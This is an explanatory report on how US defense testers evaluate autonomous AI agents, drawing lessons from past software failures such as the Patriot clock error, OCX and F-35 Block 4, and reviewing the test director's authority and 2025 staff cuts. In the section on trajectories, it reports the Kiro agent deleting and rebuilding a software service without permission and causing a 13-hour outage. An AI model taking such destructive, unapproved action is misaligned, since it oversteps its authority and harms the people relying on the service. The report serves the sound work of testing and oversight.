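# Operational test and evaluation of autonomous AI agents in defense acquisition

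## What defense testers do and what an AI agent is

In the test and evaluation part of defense acquisition, engineers, analysts and military users gather evidence about a system before a force depends on it. In the United States, testing takes two main forms. Developmental testing is run by or for the program office buying the system, to find faults and check the system against its specification. In operational testing, typical users operate the system under realistic conditions so that testers can judge whether it works for its mission. Anything that runs on a military network also needs an authorization to operate (ATO), a senior official's formal acceptance of the security risk.

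These practices developed around aircraft, ships and missiles. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also styled the Department of War since 2025) is now fielding AI agents. In these systems, an AI model pursues a goal over many steps by choosing actions and calling tools, such as databases and other programs. An agent can take a different route to the same goal each time it runs, and it can save notes from one day's work and use them the next. It is an open question whether a test of such a system still predicts how it will behave in service.

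### From first tests to a fielding decision

A new military transport aircraft, for example, has a program manager, the official responsible for delivering it. Early in the program, the manager sets up a team of testers and other specialists to write a test master plan. The plan sets out the performance the aircraft must reach, the criteria for judging the results, and the decisions those results will inform.

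Developmental testing comes first, on components and subsystems and then on the whole aircraft. Testers ask technical questions: whether the aircraft carries the load in the contract, whether the navigation software works with the radios, and whether the aircraft is safe to fly. If it fails, the engineers revise the design. In the Air Force, the 412th Test Wing at Edwards Air Force Base does much of this testing. It flies more than 1,900 test missions a year, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of how the Department of the Air Force (DAF) tests AI.

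If it passes, an operational test agency takes over. This is a military service's own test organization, which is independent of the program office and reports to the head of the service. The Department of Defense instruction *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets the rules for its work. Trained operators must use the aircraft in dedicated field tests, together with the other systems it needs, under realistic combat conditions and against representative threats. The test article, the exact version under test, must match the planned production version, including its software. The manufacturer's employees may take part only in roles they would have in a real deployment. For example, an engineer who would not be at a forward airfield in wartime cannot stand by during the test to restart the mission computer.

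An aircraft that fails operational testing returns to developmental testing. If it passes, it is ready for fielding, but the testers do not decide whether to field it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes testing, which generates data, from evaluation, which judges the data against stated criteria, and from the determination to field, which weighs that judgment alongside operational need, cost and schedule. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, a major weapons program may not go past low-rate initial production, the first small batches, until it has completed initial operational testing. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees such testing for the whole Pentagon, reports the findings to the Secretary and Congress. An acquisition official then decides whether to go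 ahead.

During fielding, the aircraft reaches initial operating capability when an ordinary unit can use it effectively. It reaches full operational capability when it can perform all its intended missions, sometimes years later. The National Academies treat full operational capability as the end of the system's testing and development. Software has no production line, so its initial operational test informs the decision to deploy rather than a production decision. Testers can run follow-on tests after modifications or new threats, and the 2024 instruction calls for "more dynamic" follow-on testing of AI-enabled systems.

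This sequence is idealized. Under the same instruction, operational testers are to reuse data from developmental tests and plan joint events where they can, so the two stages are less distinct in practice. The National Academies committee concluded that processes that sharply separate the two kinds of testing fail when applied to AI, although they had served most Air Force weapons well for some 70 years. Its evidence included briefings from Air Force test leaders. But the committee was writing in 2023 and was mostly considering models that engineers retrain on new data, so its conclusion applies to agents only by extension.

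### What operational testers judge

Title 10, as published by govinfo, defines operational testing as testing to determine the effectiveness and suitability of equipment for use in combat "by typical military users". The Pentagon's instruction adds survivability and lethality where they apply.

Effectiveness is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions in a contested environment. A transport aircraft can meet its entire specification and still be ineffective if a squadron flying it cannot get supplies into a short airstrip at night while an enemy jams the aircraft's navigation.

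Suitability is the degree to which a force can field the system and keep it in use. It covers reliability, maintenance, training, manpower and documentation. An aircraft can be effective when it flies and still be unsuitable because it spends four days out of five in the hangar waiting for parts.

Survivability is the degree to which the system and its users can withstand an attack and resume the mission. It covers how easily an enemy can find and engage the aircraft, how badly a hit damages it, and how long recovery takes. The attack can be a missile strike or a cyberattack on the mission computer.

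Lethality is the degree to which a weapon can destroy, disrupt or degrade the functions its target needs. A transport aircraft has no lethality to measure. For an anti-ship missile, testers would ask how many hits it takes to put a ship out of action, and what else the missile damages.

### The parts of an agent

A hypothetical force-allocation agent, modeled on one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, works for a headquarters that commands many units across a theater. It reads unit status reports, queries logistics databases, and proposes reassignments for a commander to approve. Richard and colleagues break such systems into generic components but caution that a real military agent need not have exactly this form.

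| Part | What it does | In the force-allocation agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Interprets text and data, reasons, selects the next action | A large language model reads the reports and picks what to look up |
| Control loop (orchestrator) | Calls the model repeatedly, runs the actions it selects, returns the results | Software passes each query to a database and the answer back to the model |
| Memory | Holds the working context, plus notes and records that last between sessions | A note that one company's reports usually run a day late |
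| Tools | The set of functions the agent can call | Queries to the maintenance, fuel and personnel databases |
| Delegated agents | Further agents that take on pieces of the task | A subagent that estimates road travel times |
| Operator interface | Carries instructions in and proposals out, and lets a person override | A screen on which the commander approves, amends or rejects a reassignment |

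In a single run, the staff might ask for enough trucks to support a river crossing in three days. The control loop passes the request and the latest status reports to the model. One transport company reports that 14 of its 20 trucks work, so the model issues a query to the maintenance database. The loop runs the query, which shows that parts for the other six trucks will arrive in five days, too late for the crossing. The model then requests the locations of other transport companies and assigns a subagent to estimate each company's travel time. Based on the estimates, the agent proposes moving a second company up from a rear depot, and the commander approves.

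The designers supplied the tools and the staff supplied the goal, but nobody scripted that sequence of lookups. The model chose each step based on the results so far.

### Why behavior is a trajectory

An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its steps, tool calls and results in one run. Richard and colleagues argue that testers have to examine the trajectory, rather than the final output, as the unit of behavior.

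Suppose a tester runs the force-allocation agent again with the same request and reports. This time the model skips the maintenance database, assumes from an old note that the six trucks are beyond repair, and proposes the same second company in exactly the same words. A tester who scored only the proposals would mark both correct, although the second was right by luck. The same assumption would lead to a wrong proposal if the parts were already in the warehouse.

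An agent can also cause harm partway through a run. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) describes a case, first reported by the *Financial Times*, involving Kiro, an Amazon Web Services agent. Kiro purportedly decided the best way to upgrade a software service was to delete it and start over, and it could do so without a person's permission. The outage lasted 13 hours. A tester who inspected only the rebuilt service would have missed the problem.

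An agent can also take many paths through the same task. If it has three reasonable queries to choose from at each of ten steps, it can take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different routes, not counting different wordings of each query. Because every result feeds the next step, a small early difference can grow. Richard and colleagues conclude that a repeatable test case produces a range of trajectories where a tester might expect one result. Memory and tools add to the difficulty, because memory can leave the agent in a different state from the one the testers examined, and its set of tools can grow beyond the configuration that officials certified.

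Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 test practices described in 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They did not test any agents, so their claim that agents strain established methods is an inference from how both work. They acknowledge that classified programs may already have partial answers. The inference looks sound for the basic mechanism, which anyone can observe by running an agent twice, but only trials could establish how much it matters for a given military task.

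The four operational judgments carry over to the force-allocation agent. Testers would judge effectiveness by how well the headquarters performs with the agent, so a flawless proposal that arrives after the crossing would have no value. Suitability would include whether a new shift of staff officers can learn to use the agent and whether it still works over a poor connection. Survivability would cover forged status reports, attacks on the server, and the time the staff needs to restore a clean memory afterwards. Lethality does not apply directly because the agent fires no weapons, but a bad reassignment could leave a unit without the ammunition its own lethality depends on.

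### Autopilots, classifiers, chatbots and uncrewed vehicles

Much military software called AI is not an agent in this sense. An autopilot acts continuously and without help, but its inputs come from a known set of sensors, its outputs go to a known set of controls, and engineers wrote the rule that connects them. Testers can vary speed, altitude and wind across the permitted range and estimate with some confidence how the autopilot will behave between test points.

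An image classifier is even simpler. Maven, the project the Pentagon established in 2017, began as software to detect and identify objects in imagery and video. A classifier assigns labels to a picture, and testers can compare them with labels that human analysts have agreed on. A mistake on one picture does not change which picture the system processes next.

A chatbot is closer to an agent and may run on the same model, but it answers a question and leaves any action to the person who asked. Richard and colleagues leave out generative AI that gives a single answer and retains no context, along with narrow rule-based systems and classical machine learning. They also treat agency as a matter of degree, which seems right, because a chatbot that gains a search tool and a lasting memory has moved some way toward being an agent.

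Some uncrewed vehicles behave like AI agents and others don't. The Pentagon's definition of AI, as quoted in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's audit agency, includes machines that act "digitally or as the smart software behind autonomous physical systems". A drone that flies from one preset waypoint to the next is just running an autopilot. A drone that receives an objective, picks its own search pattern and changes the plan when it finds something has a trajectory in the full sense, and its testers face many of the same problems. It usually differs from the force-allocation agent in the range of things it can do. A drone has a fixed set of motors and sensors, and physics limits where it can be a minute from now, while a software agent can gain access to a new database overnight.

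### What the Pentagon is fielding

Agent Network is the most prominent program. The Department of War announced it in June 2026 in the press release *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, which describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the work with the military commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. Agent Network builds on command-and-control software from Palantir, whose technology underpins the Maven Smart System, and on work by Lumbra, a newer firm that coordinates agents. According to the release, Agent Network does not select or strike targets, and commanders make every decision. The Pentagon promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight"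 throughout development and fielding, but the release names no test organization or criteria.

Far more agents come from the staff themselves. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models, opened in December 2025. Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) reported that Google began introducing agents there in March 2026 for routine jobs on unclassified networks. The tool for making them, Agent Designer, requires no coding. According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, the user describes a task in plain language, and the resulting agent can draw on several data sources, carry out multi-step work and be shared with a whole team immediately.

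By mid-April, Breaking Defense reported, personnel had built more than 103,000 agents and used them in 1.1 million sessions, where a session is one use of one agent by one person. That averages about eleven sessions per agent, but popular agents account for thousands each, so a great many others must have had only a few. Drafting after-action reports and staff estimates was among the most common uses. By late June the Department of War was counting "hundreds of thousands" of agents. According to GAO, officials had reported 378 AI use cases across the department as of February 2026. One use case may cover many agents, but an inventory of that size was clearly not built to track agents individually.

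Officials have given different counts of GenAI.mil users. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, who said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform and about 500,000 seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. The same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported that higher figure from another senior official. The two figures can't both be right if they count the same people in the same way. Mazol also said that the most advanced models would move onto the secret and top-secret networks.

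Some commands are going beyond office work. Lawrence (2026) reports in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team of agents with separate roles, such as network analyst. The closest real setting to the force-allocation example is Transportation Command, which moves US forces and supplies around the world. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that technical staff built dozens of apps, including AI bots, alongside the command's operators during the Iran war.

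The agents on GenAI.mil have an ATO, which an official cited to Breaking Defense as proof of rigorous security controls. The ATO is evidence about how well information is protected, but it doesn't establish whether a staff estimate drafted by an agent is good, which is the kind of question operational testing is meant to answer. In GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described his office's approach as "get to 80%, then put it through its paces", find what is broken, fix it and repeat. Under this approach, users do much of the searching for faults while they work, whereas most of the search for faults in the transport aircraft takes place before an ordinary squadron receives it.

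## What past software programs show about testing too late

American forces have discovered serious software faults in combat, and some programs have failed their first realistic tests after spending billions. Six cases from the past four decades show how this happened: the Sergeant York air-defense gun, the Patriot missile system in 1991 and again in 2003, an Air Force logistics system, the ground control system for GPS, and the software upgrades to the F-35 fighter. None involved an AI agent, but in each, people relied on a computer system they understood less well than they thought.

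### What makes a test realistic

Operational realism is how closely a test reproduces the service conditions that affect whether a mission succeeds. Those conditions include the operators, the software version, the equipment the system connects to, the terrain, the enemy, and how a unit uses the system, such as how long the system runs without a break.

A realistic test does not have to copy war in every detail. If mud has no effect on a radio, testers can leave out the mud. But they have to decide in advance which conditions matter, and they can be wrong.

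Realism also makes results harder to interpret. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the test director's office, describes several levels of flight test for the F-35. At the simplest level, pilots try a new function in a small, tightly controlled scenario, often with unfinished software. They also fly in large exercises alongside other types of aircraft. In dedicated operational tests, they fly whole missions with the software that squadrons will receive, against varying numbers of enemy aircraft and ground threats. The cause of a fault is easier to find in a small scenario because little else is going on. Testers need a full mission to see whether the fault matters, but a lost engagement can have many causes.

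### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

Engineers designed the Patriot, an Army surface-to-air missile system, to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles, moving often and running for only a few hours in one place. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used it to protect fixed sites from Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, which flew more than twice as fast as the targets Patriot was designed to hit. On February 25, a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, that had run for more than four days without a restart failed to track an incoming Scud. The missile struck an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a rounding error.

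When the radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be a moment later and examines only that small region, called the range gate. If the gate is in the wrong place, the system ignores the missile. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and on the time. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer converted the count into seconds with only 24 bits of precision. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal. The computer cut off the remaining digits and so lost about 0.000000095 seconds on every tick. Over 100 hours, the losses added up:

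100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 ticks = 3,600,000 ticks

3,600,000 ticks × 0.0000000954 seconds ≈ 0.343 seconds

GAO calculated that a timing error of a third of a second shifted the range gate by 687 meters, which implies a Scud speed of about 2,000 meters per second. At 3,750 miles per hour, the speed GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift would be closer to 575 meters. Either figure is several times the shift needed to lose the target.

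The Army had a warning two weeks before the attack. On February 11, the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours of continuous running. The system would lose a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent, and because the shift grows in proportion to running time, that would happen after 20 hours. At 100 hours the shift was 250 percent, so the radar was searching two and a half gate widths away from the missile.

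According to GAO, Army officials did not use the Israeli data to work out that limit because they assumed that other crews were not running the system for eight hours at a time. They released a software correction on February 16, and on February 21 they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but they didn't specify how long was too long. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock, so with a stated time limit, the Dhahran battery could have had a working range gate.

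The corrected software arrived at Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack. Drawing on Army documents, *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (Seattle Times, 1991) reported that it had reached Saudi Arabia on February 24. Both dates can be right if the software was still in transit within the country, which would fit with GAO attributing the delay to wartime transport.

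The tests in this case lacked a long continuous run. A simulated Scud attack after a day of continuous operation would have exposed the fault, and the Army ran an endurance test after the war. But testers who faithfully reproduced the original European mission could have missed the fault, because the error stays small when the system shuts down and moves every few hours, a pattern of use that commanders later abandoned. American commanders had also declined to attach data recorders because they feared the recorders might cause a shutdown. The Israelis attached them and found the problem in the recordings.

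### Friendly aircraft over Iraq

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down an American and a British aircraft, killing three aircrew. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reported that Patriots appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Two of the eleven engagements were therefore against friendly aircraft, which matches the 18 percent friendly-fire rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot bombed the radar.

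According to SpaceNews, a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, concluded that the Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets. It also blamed poor identification of friendly aircraft and the failure to combine Patriot radar data with data from other sensors. The operators' training also contributed to the problem. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that this training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills operators needed to follow all the aircraft around them had "atrophied".

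Patriot testing also had a gap. In its 2005 assessment, DOT&E wrote that evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulators that presented realistic types and numbers of targets, "including friendly aircraft". Friendly aircraft matter because a system that fires at everything gets a perfect score in a test where every target is hostile.

Better tests might not have saved the aircrews, because people already knew about the weakness. The task force called the problem "not exactly a surprise" and remained "puzzled" that it had never received a robust fix, as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

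Testing with ordinary users can expose this sort of trouble before it does harm. DOT&E recently assessed a billing component of the military's health record system. Medical staff could document care, but front-desk staff often failed to collect details that the billing office needed, partly because they had too little training for the extra work. Other staff then had to correct claims by hand. A software engineer checking each screen separately could easily have missed the problem.

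### Parts that meet for the first time

The Next Generation Operational Control System, or OCX, was supposed to replace the ground system that commands GPS satellites and keeps their signals accurate. The contractor, Raytheon, tested it at the factory over several years. In July 2025 the Space Force accepted OCX with some problems from the factory still unresolved, and began extensive testing of how it worked with the satellites, other ground systems and user equipment.

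Those tests found problems "across a broad range of capability areas" that would have put existing military and civilian GPS services at risk, according to the U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026). The Pentagon cancelled OCX on April 17, 2026, nine months after accepting it. The Space Force put the cost at about $6.27 billion as of January, while GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) puts it at more than $7 billion over more than 13 years of development. According to GAO, satellites already in orbit cannot fully use some of their most advanced capabilities without the new system.

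The integrated tests kept a harmful system away from GPS, which much of the world relies on, but they came far too late to save the money. It is hard to prove that earlier integration would have rescued OCX, which had a long history of delay. Over the same decade, though, the Space Force successfully upgraded the old ground system in small steps, and it is now staying with that system. DefenseScoop's *Space Systems Command eyes mid-2028 for GPS sustainment upgrade contract* (2026) reported in November that the Space Force was looking for a company to maintain and continuously upgrade it, with an award planned for mid-2028.

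The F-35 shows that integration can fail repeatedly in a system that has been flying for years. Its current modernization program, Block 4, was supposed to deliver new capabilities in frequent software releases. Each release needed more builds (intermediate versions for testing) than the program had planned:

| Software release | Builds planned | Builds needed | First test flight to fielding |
|---|---|---|---|
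| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | 13 months |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | 13 months |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | More than 45 months |

The operational test team, drawn from the United States, Britain and Australia, stopped testing 30R08 in February 2024 because of critical faults and unstable software. It allowed limited testing to resume in October, but dedicated operational testing did not begin until September 2025. During that fiscal year, the team filed 17 deficiency reports on the release. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, which DOT&E took as a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing (rerunning old tests after a change to check that it has not broken anything).

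The simulator has also lagged behind. The Joint Simulation Environment in Maryland lets pilots fly combat missions that are impractical to stage on a physical range. The F-35's initial operational testing did not end until September 2023, after trials in the simulator, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024. In its March 2026 report, DOT&E expected the simulator's model of the 30R08 aircraft to be accredited, or formally found accurate enough for operational testing, during fiscal year 2027. The original plan was to field 30R08 itself in March 2023.

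DOT&E reported that the program had contracted for only one simulator model after the one due the following year, and called this unacceptable. It also warned that there would not be enough suitably equipped test aircraft to fly in realistic formations.

### When evidence does not change the decision

Newer F-35s carry upgraded computers and displays known as TR-3. Defense One (2025) reported that their software was so unstable that the Pentagon refused new jets for a year, until July 2024. The Pentagon then began accepting them with a "truncated" version that disabled some combat functions already available on older aircraft. By the end of September 2025, Lockheed Martin had delivered 158 F-35s with TR-3. According to DOT&E's March 2026 report, none of the TR-3 aircraft delivered to the US services up to that point was combat-capable, and none had completed dedicated operational testing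 in a production-representative configuration.

The officials who accepted these jets knew about the problem. Their decision is defensible, since a jet with limited software can still train pilots and the alternative was to leave it in storage. But GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the share of time the fleet could perform all its missions fell from 38 percent in fiscal 2021 to 25 percent in fiscal 2025. Air Force officials attributed part of the latest decline to new aircraft that arrived unfit for missions because of software delays, and part to scarce spares and corrosion work. Block 4 as a whole is more than $6 billion over its original estimate and at least five years late, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025).

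Air Force officials cite the F-35's combat record in reply. In *F-35 proved combat readiness during Middle East deployments, Air Force officials say* (Ceder, 2026), Major General Brian Laidlaw says the war showed "how well this airplane can perform in combat" when properly resourced. This is good evidence about the deployed squadrons, which had priority for support and probably flew older configurations. It is weak evidence about the new software, and the officials had an interest in giving a favorable account.

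The Army went further with the Sergeant York, a radar-guided gun on a tank chassis meant to protect armored units from aircraft and helicopters. It ordered production guns in 1982, although early trials had exposed problems with the radar and with reliability. In 1985, soldiers finally used the gun in realistic exercises against attacking aircraft. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the program that August, judging that the gun improved too little on existing weapons to justify the remaining expense. By then the program had spent about $1.8 billion and built some 50 guns.

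### Requirements that no test could mend

Even if the Sergeant York had worked perfectly, it would have had trouble because its guns reached only about four kilometers, and by the mid-1980s Soviet helicopters could carry missiles with a longer range. Fixing this problem would have required a different weapon, even if a test revealed it.

The Air Force's Expeditionary Combat Support System, a logistics program begun in the mid-2000s, had a more basic problem. Its plan to replace more than 200 older systems with one commercial software package required the Air Force to change how thousands of people ordered, moved and accounted for supplies. The service cancelled the program in November 2012, after spending about $1 billion and getting almost nothing usable. Finishing even a quarter of the original scope would have cost about $1.1 billion more and taken until 2020.

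The Air Force recognized early on that its staff might resist the change to new processes. Senate investigators later concluded that it had never properly understood its existing processes or settled on the new ones. Testers therefore had no reliable description of the work the software should support, so a passed test would have been weak evidence that the software could support it.

### Whether testing causes the delay

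The available evidence on what delays programs is indirect, but most of it points to causes other than testing, which critics of the acquisition system have long blamed. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), which covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programs, reports that major programs take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. It attributes delays to optimistic schedules and immature technology. Between 2018 and 2025, 40 programs entered a pathway meant to be fast, 18 of them with immature technologies.

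GAO's June 2026 report adds that budget rules reward officials for committing money before they know whether a design works. The Army bought nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets that fell short of soldiers' needs and will now go into storage. Neither report names testing as a main cause of delay, but that is only weak evidence that it isn't one, because neither was designed to measure testing's effect.

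Too little testing can also cause delay. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems*, a review from the early 1990s, listed skipped integration tests among the management and technical failings that made programs late. One of its examples, an upgrade at the Cheyenne Mountain command center, was eight years behind schedule. On the F-35, the testers' stop order lasted eight months, but the 30R08 software was already 11 months past its planned release when they issued the order, and it was holding up the test. For OCX, integrated testing took nine months of a development effort that lasted more than 13 years.

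Testing does delay some programs, but it is a poor explanation for the 12-year average. Late test equipment caused the delay in two cases. The Army's new air and missile defense command system began its follow-on operational test late because the simulation tools were not ready, and remaining faults in those tools forced a retest that pushed the evaluation into 2026. The F-35's initial operational test had to wait for its simulator. DOT&E also accepts that separate contractor, developmental and operational tests duplicate work, and it wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the divisions between them.

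### Small releases and what they changed for testers

The Pentagon's main answer to finding software problems too late is the software acquisition pathway, which it set out in a 2020 instruction and now requires for software-intensive programs. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) describes the pathway's two phases. In the planning phase, a program assesses what users need and writes strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and support. In the execution phase, developers repeatedly plan, code, build and test, with users involved throughout. They first deliver a minimum viable product, the smallest version that is useful, then add to it in later releases. A continuous authorization to operate (cATO) is meant to let them release each version without a new security approval.

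If this works, a fault like those in OCX should surface when a small part of the system first connects to the real network, while the fault is still cheap to fix. Users can also reject a bad idea before the program spends a billion dollars on it.

Testers now start earlier and keep working throughout the program. The *DT&E of Software Guidebook*, from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, advises them to join a program at the beginning, introduce operational conditions into early tests, automate what they can, and share results with the other testing and certification organizations. For example, the Army's air and missile defense command system follows the traditional pathway for its hardware and the new one for its software. Each year the Army submits an updated test strategy, covering that year's planned tests, for DOT&E's approval.

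Using the pathway doesn't guarantee good engineering. Block 4 of the F-35 was also meant to be an agile program with frequent releases, but DOT&E found that it had failed to achieve this. Small releases help only if each one works and the team reruns the old tests. They also leave testers less time per release, which makes automated testing more important and full-scale trials with real units harder to schedule. The Pentagon is still surveying programs to learn which test practices work.

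The pathway's guidance has further gaps for AI programs. Lugo and Davis traced an invented AI program and a conventional software program through the required planning documents. The core guidance covered modular development and general cybersecurity well, but gave weak or no direction on training data, tracing model versions, when to retrain, and declining performance. Supplementary guidance filled some of these gaps. Their method shows what the documents require, but a capable program office may well do more.

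### Which failures could recur with agents

Unrealistic test conditions are the problem most likely to recur. If testers try the force-allocation agent in fresh one-hour sessions, and a headquarters then runs it for six months while it accumulates notes, the test would leave out the condition that causes the trouble, as happened with the Patriot. The Patriot's error grew linearly with running time, so anyone with the Israeli figures could have calculated the limit. Nobody has a comparable formula for how stale notes affect an agent's judgment, and testers would have to load the agent with months of realistic memory to find out. They would also need cases in which the right response is to leave every unit where it is, just as an air-defense test needs friendly aircraft.

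With AI agents, the main danger is probably that they will be connected to working data sources before anyone has tested the two together. A staff officer can make that connection on the day an agent is built, so a 13-year delay before integration is unlikely. Updates could also repeat the F-35's regressions, because a new model may handle one task better and another worse.

Operators are less likely to be left out when they build their own agents, as many do on GenAI.mil. But when a builder shares an agent with a whole team, colleagues start using a tool whose limits they never learned.

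Officials can overrule evidence about an agent as easily as they can about a gun. But an agent's software can automatically record every tool call, whereas the Patriot had no built-in recorder. F-35 pilots still underreport in-flight resets of their mission systems, which the maintenance system cannot log automatically. If someone reads it, a complete record makes a known fault harder to deny.

A mistaken requirement should do less damage in a small agent, because a user who finds the agent useless can delete it and lose only an afternoon's work. Large programs such as Agent Network could still repeat the logistics system's mistake by automating staff work that nobody has accurately described. Purely digital agents should not, however, leave behind unusable hardware like the 50 guns and nearly 10,000 headsets the Army was left with.

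## Independence: who tests, with what authority and what access

Officials who accepted unfinished F-35s knew what they were getting, partly because people outside the program office had tested the aircraft and reported the results. How well officials can know what they are getting with an AI agent depends on how independent its testers are, and "independent" can mean several things.

Organizational independence means that the people who build or buy a system do not control its testers' budgets, careers or conclusions. Authority is what testers can do with a bad result, such as holding up the program or reporting to someone who can. Access is the testers' ability to examine the system, its data and its development records.

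A tester can have organizational independence, authority or access without having the other two. A university laboratory that tests a commercial agent through its public website has organizational independence, but no authority and very little access. The vendor's engineers can look at everything, but they work for the company that wants the sale.

### The test director's legal powers

Section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code gives the test director strong organizational independence. The President appoints a civilian, with the Senate's consent and without regard to party, and must explain any removal to both houses of Congress. The director does not answer to any acquisition official and can give views directly to the Secretary without anyone's approval. The director may not run developmental tests, so the office does not judge systems it helped to fix. But the post can go without a confirmed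 holder, and Carroll Quade signed the March 2026 annual report as an official performing the director's duties.

The director's authority comes mainly from section 4171. A major weapons program cannot start operational testing until the director approves its test plan, including the funding for it, in writing. The U.S. Code also bars the program from going past low-rate initial production until that testing is complete, so a director who thinks a plan is too easy can delay the program by withholding approval. But once a system has finished its test, the director cannot stop it, however badly it performed, and can only report to the Secretary and to Congress, which controls the funding.

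Section 4171 also bars a contractor that helped develop a system from being involved "(in any way)" in setting criteria for collecting data or judging performance, under the wording in OpenJurist's *10 USC 2399*, which uses the section's old number. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, tests based only on computer models, simulations or documents do not count as operational testing.

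Section 4172 requires realistic survivability tests of major combat systems, and lethality tests of munitions and missiles, before full production. This requirement matters little for a purely digital agent, which has no physical form to fire on, but the section's waiver procedure is more relevant. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary can waive the tests if they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but must certify this to Congress and explain how the Pentagon will evaluate the system instead.

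Section 139 entitles the director to "all records and data in the Department of Defense" that the director considers necessary, including data on simulations and the evidence that they are accurate. The director may also place observers at any operational test. In a memo, DOT&E (2010) interpreted the right to data as including raw test data as well as processed results. Raw data matter for an agent because a summary that reports 95 correct proposals out of 100 does not show how the agent reached them. The right covers only records in the department, which made little difference for aircraft but makes a large one for commercial AI, because vendors keep most of their records elsewhere.

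### The service test agencies

The services run most operational tests themselves, through the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force, the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center and the Marine Corps Operational Test and Evaluation Activity. None of these is independent of its service, and a service chief may badly want the system under test, so there is good reason to have a director outside the services who approves test plans and can send observers.

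Service testers also have trouble getting access to data, even on conventional aircraft. Air Force officials struggled to get data on the T-7A, a new training jet, in time to use it, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). Cybersecurity requirements made it hard to transfer large files. The logs from several thousand agent runs could easily be large enough to cause the same problem.

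### The May 2025 cuts

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an immediate reorganization of the test director's office. His order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of good systems. The order limited the office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (Military Times, 2025).

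Before the order, the office had 126 authorized civilian positions, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). A defense official at the time gave a lower count of 94 total staff. Authorized civilian positions fell to 30 in June 2025 and later recovered, unevenly, to 45. By January 2026, the cyber assessment program had 9 of its original 10 positions, while the land warfare team had 5 of 19, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the order also led to the closure of the directorate that handled emerging technologies. That seems a strange loss in the year before the Pentagon began fielding agents in large numbers.

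The office keeps an oversight list of the programs whose test plans and results it reviews. The list held between 237 and 266 programs from fiscal 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some of that drop had causes other than the staff cuts. GAO found that some programs had finished testing, some had merged or ended, and the office had decided that others no longer needed its oversight. The number of programs per authorized civilian position still rose from about 2.1 (265 ÷ 126) to about 3.8 (173 ÷ 45), leaving out military staff and contractors.

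Action officers, the staff who assess individual programs, told GAO that they had received more programs than before, programs outside their expertise, or both. They also worried that the services could use the middle tier of acquisition, a fast pathway for prototypes and early fielding, to avoid operational testing. As of February 2026, the list included only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts.

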